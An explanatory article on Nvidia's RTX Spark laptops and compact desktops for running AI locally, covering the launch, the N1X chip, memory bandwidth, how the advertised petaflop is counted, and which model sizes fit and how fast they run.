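# Nvidia's RTX Spark laptops and desktops for running AI locally

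## What are RTX Spark laptops, and what went on sale on October 16, 2026?

RTX Spark is a family of Windows laptops and compact desktops built around a chip from Nvidia, an American company that mainly sells hardware for AI data centres. The N1X chip combines an Arm-based main processor, which Nvidia designed with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek, and an Nvidia RTX graphics processor. The two processors share up to 128GB of memory. The first laptops, from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, went on sale on October 16, 2026.

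Nvidia markets the machines for running AI on the computer itself, for creative work such as video editing and 3D rendering, and for games. In a blog post from launch week, the company described the chip as a gaming PC, a creative studio and a personal AI supercomputer in one. A Windows forum copied the post under the title *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*. The chip is not Nvidia's first for Windows PCs, as Ars Technica noted in *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026).

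### Processors and memory

A PC's main processor, or CPU, runs Windows and switches quickly between many different jobs. A graphics processor, or GPU, performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to work out the colour of every pixel on a screen, but the design also suits AI, because running an AI model is mostly multiplying and adding long rows of numbers.

In a conventional gaming PC, the GPU and CPU have separate memory, and an AI model runs at full speed only if it fits in the GPU's memory. *Sparks Fly* (2026), an Nvidia blog post on local AI, lists 24GB of graphics memory as the minimum for the simplified local setup in OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, and many graphics cards have less.

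RTX Spark machines instead have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU share. The GPU can therefore use far more memory than most graphics cards have, but not the whole pool, because Windows and open programs also need memory and Windows caps the GPU's share. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), explains that the company raised this cap on machines with a lot of memory so that they could load larger models.

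### Models, tokens and agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer adjusts them during training until the model predicts text well. A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count, which matters when buying a PC because the weights have to be in memory while the model runs.

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a program uses a model over the internet, the company that runs the model typically charges for each token the model reads or writes.

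Most people use AI in the cloud, where a computer in a data centre runs the model and sends back the answer. Running a model locally means that the user's own PC does the calculation. This requires the model's weights, and many of the best-known models are available only through their owners' servers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. Nvidia names several from the summer of 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, with 284 billion. Not every open-weight model will fit on a laptop. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, Nvidia points users to a pair of linked DGX Sparks (its small Linux desktops for AI developers) or to the much bigger DGX Station.

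An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a photo editor, so that it can carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. Nvidia's examples include an agent that sorts a crowded inbox and one that reads two years of brokerage and tax documents to find the holdings that cost their owner the most in avoidable fees, citing the file and page for every figure. Agents like these need access to private files and can do damage if they go wrong, so much of the RTX Spark launch was about software that limits what an agent can access.

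### Windows on Arm

The N1X's main processor is an Arm processor, like the ones in nearly all phones. Most Windows programs are built for x86, the other big processor family, which Intel and AMD make, and Arm processors cannot run x86 instructions. Microsoft therefore offers Windows on Arm, a version of Windows for these processors, and developers can publish Arm versions of their programs, known as "native" programs.

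Programs without a native Arm version have to run through emulation, in which a part of Windows named Prism translates their x86 instructions into Arm instructions. This usually slows them down. For example, the recent native version of Adobe's drawing program Illustrator runs up to 30% faster than the emulated one, according to *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Walker, 2026). That figure is a vendor's maximum for one program, and other programs may lose more or less speed.

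At the announcement, Microsoft listed Blender, DaVinci Resolve, Photoshop and Premiere among the programs that run natively on Arm. The engineering package MATLAB officially supports Windows on Arm through the Prism emulator. Many online games depend on anti-cheat software that must also support Arm before the game will run. Microsoft said two of the main suppliers, Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, had added that support.

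### From the June reveal to the November desktops

Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark on June 1, 2026 at GTC Taipei, its conference at the Computex trade fair. Microsoft's parallel announcement is dated May 31 because it was still that day in the United States. In *NVIDIA and Microsoft Reinvent Windows PCs for the Age of Personal AI*, Nvidia (2026) promised laptops and compact desktops "this fall" from the six makers, with Acer and Gigabyte to follow. It described laptops of 14 to 16 inches, as thin as 14 millimetres and as light as three pounds. Ars Technica reported that neither Nvidia nor its partners mentioned prices.

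Microsoft, which makes Windows, also introduced its own laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra, alongside partner models such as the ASUS ProArt P14 and P16, the Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition and the Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n.

At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin on September 3, Nvidia narrowed the launch window to October. It also confirmed that the N1X would come in a larger and a smaller version (Windows Central, *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability*). Laptops and desktops were then supposed to arrive together. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI* that both would be out within weeks.

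Preorders opened on October 7, the day of a Microsoft event in San Francisco. Prices started at $2,599 and shipping was to begin on Friday, October 16, according to Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*. Chiappetta and Killian (2026) report in *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* that much of the early keynote at the Microsoft event dealt with securing AI agents. Microsoft moved its Execution Containers out of beta that day. This software layer restricts which files, network resources and tools an agent can reach.

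The laptops went on sale on October 16 as scheduled, according to a Japanese news report, CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売* (2026). By October 28, an Nvidia blog post by Rastogi (2026), *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, described laptops from all six makers as available.

The desktops went on sale on November 18, missing the October window but still arriving in autumn, as originally promised. Only ASUS, Dell and MSI released models then. Walker lists Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft as still to come.

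### Why Nvidia and Microsoft say they built it

Nvidia announced the October 16 launch in a press release titled *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Available Today*. *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (Gibson, 2026) reproduced much of it. In the release, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, says the product combines Nvidia's existing AI technology, RTX graphics and CUDA, the programming platform for which developers write most AI software first. He says these join with Windows to make one PC "for creating, gaming and running personal AI agents". Yusuf Mehdi, an executive vice-president at Microsoft, says the company wants Windows to support hybrid intelligence, his term for AI that "can run locally when it makes sense and reach the cloud when needed".

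In its June announcement, Nvidia claimed that agents had become very popular with developers but had not spread widely because people could not run them securely and privately on their main PC. By this account, people needed hardware powerful enough to run the model locally and an operating system that could confine the agent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the goal as "unmetered intelligence", meaning AI without a charge for each use. it-daily's *Nvidia Sets October Release Date for RTX Spark AI PCs* gives similar motives for the industry at large: lower cloud costs, better privacy and faster responses.

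Privacy is a sound reason to run AI locally, within limits, but Nvidia describes the benefit inconsistently. On its product page, Nvidia writes of personal agents that "it all stays local". Walker writes only that running a supported model locally keeps "locally processed" code and files on the PC and avoids per-token charges "for those tasks". Walker's version is accurate, because Nvidia's own software is designed to send some work off the machine. Switchyard, a tool now available in the Hermes agent, sends everyday tasks to a local model and harder reasoning to a cloud model. OpenShell, the Nvidia program that enforces limits on agents, can disguise personal information in outgoing queries. A buyer's privacy therefore depends on the settings and on how often the local model is good enough.

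The saving on tokens is also real, but the buyer has paid for it in advance, with a machine that costs at least $2,599.

### What Nvidia claimed at launch

Four claims recur in nearly everything Nvidia published about RTX Spark between June and November, and each has a qualification attached somewhere.

The release gives a figure of **up to 1 petaflop of AI performance**, or a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. This is for FP4, a format that stores each number in only four bits, so the figure is not comparable with petaflops at higher precision. In a footnote to *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026), Microsoft attributes the figure to Nvidia, calls it theoretical, and says it assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic. It is a maximum under favourable conditions and was not measured on a finished laptop.

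Only the larger N1X supports **up to 128GB of unified memory**. Nvidia's product page lists the smaller version with at most 64GB, and a given laptop may have less than its chip's maximum. Memory is probably the most important specification for local AI, and it can differ widely between RTX Spark laptops.

**All-day battery life.** Microsoft made the same claim in its own announcement without giving a number of hours. According to its footnote, the claim is based on internal tests of pre-release units, and results vary significantly with use. Running a language model puts a much heavier load on the chip than writing email, so a laptop that lasts all day on email could fall far short when running a model.

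In June Nvidia said RTX Spark machines could locally run models of 120 billion parameters with up to 1 million tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once). It did not say how fast such a model would generate text, and a model that loads can still be too slow to use. The October release has a smaller example, Nvidia's own 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which is offered for "supported RTX Spark configurations", not every machine. For agents, Nvidia promised guided installation of six products, including GitHub Copilot, Hermes and OpenClaw, with no need to type commands.

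In June Nvidia promised editing of 12K video, but in the October release, which Gibson reproduces, the figure is 8K. The October claim includes the words "even when unplugged", which may explain the lower figure. Nvidia still claims the laptops can handle 3D scenes of up to 90GB, which would not fit in the memory of a 64GB model.

Nvidia claimed in June that RTX Spark would play big-budget games at 1440p and more than 100 frames per second with ray tracing, a demanding method of simulating light. That frame rate is with DLSS on. DLSS is Nvidia software that generates part of the image with AI, so the chip has less to render and frame rates can be much higher than with it off.

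## What is inside the RTX Spark chip, and what does 1 petaflop measure?

The N1X is largely the same chip as GB10, which Nvidia had already been selling for a year in the DGX Spark. GB10 reached customers in October 2025, so engineers have had time to take it apart and measure it. Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* traces the N1X's design directly to GB10. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X far behind Apple M5 Max* calls the N1X and the DGX Spark practically identical on paper, and Wccftech reports that Nvidia also used the name N1X internally for GB10. Nvidia says more vaguely that it and MediaTek "extended their collaboration" from GB10 to RTX Spark.

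The published specifications support the reviewers' account. The larger N1X has the same number and type of processor cores as GB10, the same number of graphics cores and the same maximum memory. The differences are the operating system (Windows instead of Linux), the power limit in laptops, and the addition of a cut-down version. Nvidia has published far more about GB10 than about the N1X, and most of the detailed measurements also come from GB10. This GB10 material is a good guide to the N1X's design, but a less certain one to its speed in a thin laptop.

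### Two dies in one package

GB10 consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, mounted side by side in one package. Nvidia (2025) showed the layout at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. MediaTek designed the die that holds the CPU and memory controllers, and Nvidia designed the one that holds the GPU. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both on its 3-nanometre process.

The CPU has 20 cores, each of which can run its own stream of instructions. Ten are Cortex-X925 cores, built for speed, and ten are smaller Cortex-A725 cores, which use less energy and suit background work. TechInsights confirmed this mix by opening up a GB10 and examining the die (*NVIDIA GB10 Superchip CPU Analysis*). Timm's *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* lists the same cores for the N1X.

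Nvidia markets this CPU as "Grace", a name it also uses for a data-centre processor. In its June release, Nvidia describes a "custom CPU design" made with MediaTek. The cores are standard Arm designs, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). The custom work is in the parts around them, such as the memory system and the connection to the GPU.

The GPU uses Blackwell, the same architecture as Nvidia's recent data-centre AI chips. It has 6,144 simple arithmetic units called CUDA cores. If each core does a multiplication and an addition about 2.5 billion times a second, the total is 31 trillion operations per second, the figure Nvidia gives for GB10 with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The petaflop figure is for the GPU's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together and do most of the computation when an AI model runs.

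A desktop RTX 5070 graphics card also has 6,144 CUDA cores, but core count alone does not determine speed. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptops, desktops arrive in October from six manufacturers* (2026) puts the N1X's graphics on par with the laptop RTX 5070, which is slower than the desktop card.

A connection called NVLink-C2C joins the two dies and carries 300 GB/s in each direction, or 600 GB/s in total. The GPU die has no memory controllers, so, as heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* explains, anything that isn't in the GPU's 24MB of cache (a small, very fast store on the die) has to come across the link from MediaTek's die. HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?* points out that 300 GB/s in one direction is enough to carry everything the memory can deliver, although the detour adds an unknown amount of delay and power use.

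Heise also noticed that GB10's circuits for encoding and decoding video are on the GPU die. Designers of laptop chips usually put them on the other die so that the GPU can switch off while someone watches a film. On GB10 the GPU has to stay on, and if the N1X keeps this layout, video playback will probably use more battery than it needs to.

### The two versions

Nvidia calls both versions of the chip N1X, but buyers can use the core counts to tell which one a laptop contains. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* described the two configurations when Nvidia announced them on September 3, 2026.

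| | Larger N1X | Smaller N1X |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20 | 18 |
| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 5,120 |
| Memory, as announced on September 3 | 24 to 128GB | 24 to 32GB |
| Maximum memory on Nvidia's product page | 128GB | 64GB |
| Power limit in laptops | 45 to 80 watts | 45 to 80 watts |
| Sold in | Laptops and compact desktops | Laptops only |

The two memory figures for the smaller version do not agree. Nvidia may have raised the limit after September, or the product page may list what the chip supports rather than what laptop makers build. Anyone who wants the smaller chip with 64GB should check that such a laptop is on sale.

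Nvidia does not say which two CPU cores the smaller version loses. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) repeats a rumour that it keeps nine of each type. The GPU is cut more, losing a sixth of its CUDA cores. Tom's Hardware reported on leaked documents from 2024 that describe a lesser chip, the N1, with 10 or 12 CPU cores. Nvidia's RTX Spark page does not list the N1.

### How fast is the memory?

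Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a language model running locally can generate text. Nvidia's specification table for RTX Spark lists the type and amount of memory but not its bandwidth.

Nvidia lists GB10's memory bandwidth as 273 GB/s in the DGX Spark's specifications. The chip's connection to its memory is 256 bits wide, so it moves 32 bytes at a time, and 8,533 million transfers a second gives 273 GB/s. Nvidia's Hot Chips slides give about 301 GB/s, a figure based on the fastest memory the chip supports, which makes 9,400 million transfers a second. Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* found that the memory in an actual machine reported the lower speed.

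The N1X uses LPDDR5X memory, as GB10 does, and HotHardware reports that it has the same 256-bit memory connection. Its bandwidth therefore equals GB10's if laptop makers fit memory of the same speed. Nvidia has not given a figure, so 273 GB/s is the sensible assumption. GB10's design allows at most 301 GB/s.

Some reports, including a Notebookcheck article, give a figure of 600 GB/s. That is the speed of the link between the dies, counting both directions. Data cannot cross the link faster than the memory supplies it, so a model could use at most about half that speed.

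GB10's 273 GB/s is ordinary among laptop chips with a large pool of unified memory. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) lists 256 GB/s for AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ and 546 GB/s for Apple's M4 Max. Apple's newer M5 Max reaches 614 GB/s in its faster version. A desktop RTX 5070 has 672 GB/s, nearly two and a half times GB10's figure, but only 12GB of memory. LPDDR5X is cheap and uses little power for its capacity, so a thin laptop can hold 128GB of it, but its bandwidth is modest.

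GB10 has a shorter delay between requesting data from memory and receiving it. Chips and Cheese measured 113 nanoseconds from the CPU, compared with more than 140 on AMD's chip. One likely reason is that GB10's CPU cores are on the same die as the memory controllers.

Real programs get less than the full 273 GB/s. Zhang and Ma measured between 190 and 257 GB/s on a DGX Spark, depending on the order in which the programs read the memory. Even with every core busy, the CPU reached at most 60% of the 273 GB/s.

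Unified memory also has a drawback that the launch material doesn't mention. The CPU and GPU share the same bandwidth, and the GPU usually gets more of it because it can have thousands of requests waiting at once. Zhang and Ma ran a language model on the GPU while the CPU did four memory-heavy jobs, such as estimating distances from a pair of camera images. The CPU jobs took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the same jobs did not slow down. Restricting the model to a sixth of the GPU barely reduced the slowdown on unified memory.

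These were robot tasks that use memory heavily, and a word processor would slow down much less. But Nvidia is selling RTX Spark for agents that work in the background while the owner does something else. That may well be video editing or compiling code, which could slow down noticeably whenever the agent's model is generating text.

### What the petaflop counts

Nvidia reaches 1 petaflop by counting operations on very small numbers and by including operations that the chip skips.

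The small numbers are in FP4, a four-bit format that can represent only 16 different values, which is very coarse for a model's weights. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, partly compensates by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor that stretches or shrinks the 16 values to fit the block. Nvidia says this loses less than 1% accuracy compared with eight-bit numbers, though the loss can differ between models and tasks. GB10's Tensor Cores can process four-bit numbers about twice as fast as eight-bit ones.

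The skipped operations come from sparsity. If two out of every four weights are zero, the Tensor Cores can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. The advertised 1 petaflop includes the skipped operations, so the chip actually performs about half a quadrillion operations per second at that rate. A model benefits only if its weights follow this pattern. Most models' weights do not, because someone has to set half of them to zero and then usually train the model further to recover lost accuracy.

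Like Microsoft, Nvidia discloses the use of sparsity in a footnote, which appears in its DGX Spark datasheet (Nvidia, 2026). A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *1PFLOP* calls the resulting number a peak.

The peak is achievable, at least on GB10. Another forum post, *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, describes a test program that reached 1,022 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 512 trillion without. Software can easily lose half of that speed, because the chip has two instructions for four-bit numbers, one that packs two into each byte and another that stores only one. A program that uses the unpacked instruction gets 256 trillion operations per second without sparsity. The speed a user gets therefore depends partly on how well the software's developers know the chip.

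Most open-weight models also come in 8-bit or 16-bit versions, and the speed drops further in those formats. StorageReview measured GB10 at about 208 trillion operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format, and about 100 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

| Type of arithmetic on GB10 | Trillion operations per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 1,022 | Measured, developer forum |
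| 4-bit, dense (no sparsity) | 512 | Measured, developer forum |
| 8-bit, dense | 208 | Measured, StorageReview |
| 16-bit, dense | 100 | Measured, StorageReview |
| 32-bit, on the CUDA cores | 31 | Nvidia's specification |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the forum program is designed to reach the theoretical limit, while StorageReview's test measures the best speed of ordinary matrix multiplications, which is always somewhat lower. This is why speed falls by more than half from 4-bit to 8-bit. Even so, a 16-bit model on GB10 gets roughly a tenth of the advertised figure.

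Sparsity also distorts comparisons with Nvidia's bigger chips. The Hot Chips slides list 15 petaflops for a data-centre Blackwell GPU, labelled as dense, and 1,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) for GB10, without that label. The data-centre GPU is about 30 times as fast when both are counted as dense, rather than the 15 times you would get by dividing the listed figures.

Nvidia gives no separate figure for the smaller N1X, whose GPU has five-sixths as many CUDA cores as the larger version. If the Tensor Cores are reduced in proportion and run at the same clock speed, it would reach about 830 trillion operations per second with sparsity and a little over 400 trillion without, so "up to 1 petaflop" would describe only the larger version.

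### What 80 watts does to the speed

All of those measurements come from a desktop machine. A chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has and how many cycles they run each second, and running more cycles per second takes more power. In the forum test that reached 1,022 trillion operations a second, the GPU ran at about 2.6 billion cycles a second, or 2.6 GHz. Nvidia rates GB10 at 140 watts. In a laptop, the N1X's CPU and GPU share at most 80 watts.

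A DGX Spark can draw 200 watts, and a forum user asked Nvidia in *Two questions for nVidia about the RTX Systems* how a similar chip can perform as well on less than half of that. Part of the answer is that the 200 watts are for the whole machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, Nvidia allots 140 watts of the machine's power supply to the GB10 chip and the rest to the fast network chip and other parts. The fair comparison is therefore between RTX Spark's 80 watts and GB10's 140, which is still a cut of more than 40%.

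Speed should fall by much less than that. A higher clock speed also needs a higher voltage, so the last few hundred megahertz use by far the most power per megahertz, and giving them up saves a lot of power for a small loss of speed. Timm reports Nvidia's estimate that the N1X is up to 15% faster in the compact desktops, where it may also use 140 watts, than in laptops. If that held for Tensor Core arithmetic, a laptop at its full 80 watts would perform about 890 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 445 trillion without.

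That is an optimistic estimate for many laptops. Eighty watts is the top of the range, and manufacturers can set the limit as low as 45 watts. Nvidia hasn't published a speed for that setting. Thin laptops with small fans are the most likely to have a low limit, so two models with the same N1X and the same memory could differ in speed. HotHardware also expected the chip to exceed its rated power in short bursts. A one-minute benchmark may run during such a burst, but an agent that works through a folder of documents for an hour will run at whatever speed the cooling can sustain.

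The smaller N1X has fewer cores but the same power range of 45 to 80 watts. In a laptop with a tight power limit, it could run those cores at a higher clock speed, so its performance disadvantage might be smaller than the one-sixth difference in core count.

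## What size of AI model fits in the memory, and what limits its speed?

The memory a model's weights need is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, so its weights need 54GB at 16 bits each. Q4_K_M, a popular compressed format, averages about 4.85 bits per weight, which reduces the total to about 16.4GB (27 × 4.85 ÷ 8).

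Formats called "4-bit" nearly always use a little more than four bits per weight because they also store scale factors. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight, and Q8_0, a common 8-bit format, uses 8.5.

The weights usually take up the most memory. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text, and Windows and other open programs use some too.

### The KV cache

Each time a language model writes a token, its attention layers compare the current position with every earlier token in the text. Redoing all the earlier calculations for every new token would be very slow, so the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each attention layer. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is:

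attention layers × KV heads per layer × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number × tokens

A head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. The 2 accounts for the software storing both a key and a value.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) does this calculation for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Bolt has 88 layers, but only eight are attention layers, each with two KV heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for each token take 8,192 bytes. A context of 128K tokens (131,072) needs 1,024 MiB, or about 1.1GB. The software reported the same figure when Bartlett ran the model.

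Forty of Bolt's other layers are Mamba layers, which condense the earlier text into a state of fixed size. That state took up 165 MiB with both a 32K and a 128K context. If all 88 layers were attention layers of the same design, the cache would be 11 times as large, at nearly 12GB. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore need very different amounts of memory to process a long document.

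Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly halves its size but can slow the model down. With about 100,000 tokens already in the cache, Bartlett's graphics card generated 82 tokens per second with the 16-bit cache and 61 with the 8-bit one. Each figure comes from a single run.

### What fits in 24, 32, 64 and 128GB

Windows, a browser and a few other programs can easily use 8GB of memory. Even on Linux, a model can't use all the memory in a 64GB machine. StorageReview ran out at 58.8GB on a Dell desktop with the GB10 chip, according to a headline in Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026).

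The table below sets aside 8GB for Windows and other programs, then an eighth of what remains for the KV cache and other working memory. Both allowances are rough assumptions. Someone who edits video while a model runs should allow much more than 8GB, and Windows' cap on the GPU's share of memory may lower the size limits further.

| Machine | Left for weights | Largest model at 4.85 bits | At 8.5 bits | At 16 bits |
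|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24GB | 14GB | 23 billion | 13 billion | 7 billion |
| 32GB | 21GB | 34 billion | 19 billion | 10 billion |
| 64GB | 49GB | 80 billion | 46 billion | 24 billion |
| 128GB | 105GB | 173 billion | 98 billion | 52 billion |

A 24GB machine is slightly too small for Qwen3.8-27B in Q4_K_M, unless the owner closes nearly everything else. A 32GB machine can hold it with some room left for a long text. Going from 32GB to 64GB more than doubles the size of model that fits, because the 8GB set aside for Windows stays the same.

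Even 128GB is restrictive for some well-known models. Qwen3 235B uses more than 120GB at four-bit precision, including overhead, so Nvidia ran it on two linked DGX Sparks. The pair generated about 12 tokens per second.

### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it reads the prompt, and during decode it writes the answer. These stages put very different demands on the chip.

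The whole prompt is available from the start, so the GPU can process many of its tokens together. It reads a block of weights from memory once and uses it for hundreds of tokens. This keeps the arithmetic units busy during prefill, so their speed is the main limit.

During decode, the model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the GPU has to read all the weights it needs from memory for every token, but it does only a small amount of arithmetic with them. As a result, the arithmetic units spend most of the time waiting for memory.

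By Nvidia's own figures, a DGX Spark running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, read about 10,260 prompt tokens per second but generated only 39. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The machine was therefore doing about 164 trillion operations per second while reading the prompt (prefill) and about 0.6 trillion while generating tokens (decode). The decode rate is around 0.1% of GB10's peak for dense four-bit arithmetic.

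Tom's Hardware found the same pattern when it compared GB10 with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, which has nearly the same memory bandwidth but much less computing power. GB10 was much faster at prefill. Its lead was smaller in decode, where the two chips were close with the dense model Gemma 3 27B.

The petaflop Nvidia advertises therefore mostly affects how long a user waits for an answer to begin. A laptop's power limit should also slow prefill more than decode, because a lower GPU clock speed reduces arithmetic speed but leaves memory bandwidth largely unchanged.

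### The speed limit for one user

If the GPU has to read the weights once for every token, the maximum decode speed is easy to calculate:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. At the 273 GB/s assumed for the N1X, reading 16.4 GB of weights per token limits the speed to about 17 tokens per second (273 ÷ 16.4). Voltgrid News reports that StorageReview measured 13.1 tokens per second on an RTX Spark desktop, or 79% of the limit. At that speed, the chip was reading about 214 GB of weights per second, well within the range that Zhang and Ma measured on a DGX Spark.

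The speed limit falls as a conversation gets longer, because the GPU also has to read the KV cache for each token. This has little effect on a model with a small cache, such as Bolt, which lost about 10% of its speed on Bartlett's card between 4,000 and 102,000 tokens of context. A model with attention in every layer would usually lose more.

A model can therefore fit in a machine's memory but run too slowly for some tasks because of limited memory bandwidth. Ripple-65B, a dense coding model from Ricursive, is a 38.8GB file in Q4_K_M, according to *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (Bartlett, 2026). It would fit comfortably on a 64GB RTX Spark laptop, but could generate at most seven tokens per second. That speed is tolerable for a short answer but painfully slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task.

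Quantizing a model to half as many bits per weight halves the memory it needs and doubles its maximum decode speed. A model can also decode faster if it reads only some of its weights for each token.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many small parts called experts. For each token, a component called a router picks a few experts in each layer. The GPU reads only those experts, but every expert has to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. The design therefore suits RTX Spark, which has large memory but modest bandwidth.

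Model names often give both numbers. In Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B, 74B is the total number of parameters and A9B means about 9 billion are active for each token. The full name ends in "24GB", although 74 billion weights at four bits each need 37GB.

Nvidia's technical paper, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), explains that the experts, which make up more than nine-tenths of the model, use 2.0625 bits per weight. More sensitive parts use between 4.5 and 32 bits, which brings the average to about 2.4 bits.

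| Part of Bolt | Memory |
|---|---|
| Experts, at about 2 bits | 17.5GB |
| All other weights, at 4.5 to 32 bits | 4.5GB |
| KV cache, Mamba state and buffers at 128K context | 0.9GB |
| Draft model, which speeds up decode | 1.0GB |
| **Total for text** | **23.8GB** |
| Image component | 1.7GB |

"24GB" is therefore only the memory that the model itself needs for text with a 128K context. Bartlett fitted the model and the full context on a graphics card with 24GB of its own memory, with about 2.3GB to spare, but without the draft model. A 24GB RTX Spark laptop must also hold Windows in the same memory, so Bolt will not fit in practice. Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, recommends 32GB for short texts and 48 to 64GB for more headroom in its guide *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*. With images and a long context, even 32GB is very tight.

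At 273 GB/s, Bolt can generate at most about 57 tokens per second, because it has to read about 4.8GB of weights for each token. The 4.8GB is the sum of the parts that every token uses, taken from Nvidia's memory table, and nine experts in each layer that has them. Multiplying Bolt's nine billion active weights by its average of 2.4 bits would give only 2.7GB per token, and a limit of about 100 tokens per second. That estimate is too high because the experts bring the average down, and most of them aren't used for any given token, while the parts that every token uses have more bits per weight.

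### What Bolt's compression costs

Nvidia made Bolt in two main steps, starting from Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active.

Nvidia began by removing experts. The original model has 512 in each expert layer and uses 22 for each token. Bolt has between 240 and 496 narrower experts in each of these layers and uses nine for each token. While Nvidia trained the shrinking model to imitate the original's predictions, a small additional network learned how much to cut from each layer. This took 128 data-centre GPUs about 64 hours. Nvidia then trained Bolt further on images, tool use and programming tasks.

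The result still filled 148GB at 16 bits per weight, so Nvidia quantized it to 22GB. Simply rounding weights to two bits severely damages a model. To repair some of the damage, Nvidia trained the two-bit model on 26 billion tokens to match the predictions of the 16-bit version. The paper describes this quantization as lossy by design, on the grounds that a large model at two bits is more capable than a small one at four bits in the same space.

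Nvidia's benchmark scores show the loss at each step. The last column is for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which needs about 21GB at 4.85 bits and so is an alternative use of the same memory.

| Benchmark | Super, 16-bit | Bolt, 16-bit | Bolt, as released | Qwen3.6 35B, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 34.5 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
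| BrowseComp (web research) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 |

Factual recall drops the most, by about a third from the original, which puts it below Qwen's. Reasoning about science questions hardly changes. This trade-off is sensible for an agent that can look facts up, but not for someone who wants to ask questions offline.

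Bolt clearly beat Qwen on the agent tasks in Nvidia's tests, even though Qwen ran uncompressed. Qwen would probably score slightly lower if compressed to fit the same machine. The scores do not prove that using more parameters at two bits each is better in general, because the models were also trained differently. In Bartlett's independent test, both models correctly classified 22 of 47 requests to an agent. That test was small, covered one narrow skill and had reasoning switched off, so it is weak evidence about long agent tasks, but it is a reason not to expect Bolt to be better at everything.

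### Getting more than one token from each reading

Dividing memory bandwidth by the gigabytes of weights read gives the maximum tokens per second if the GPU produces one token per read. Software can exceed this limit by producing more than one token per read.

One way is batching, which means handling several requests at once. The GPU reads a block of weights and applies it to the next token of every request before reading the next block. In StorageReview's test, the same desktop that generated 13.1 tokens per second for one request generated a total of 40.0 for eight, about three times as many. Each request got only five tokens per second, so each user waited longer.

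Running eight requests at once did not give eight times the output, probably because the arithmetic and the eight separate KV caches became the limits. Memory bandwidth for the weights no longer limited speed, since generating 40 tokens per second in batches of eight requires the GPU to read the weights only five times a second, or about 82 GB/s. Batching also helps less with a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests use different experts and the GPU has to read all the experts they use.

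One person chatting with a model gets no benefit from this, but an agent that splits a job into several parallel tasks can. Each task needs its own KV cache, which adds to the total memory needed.

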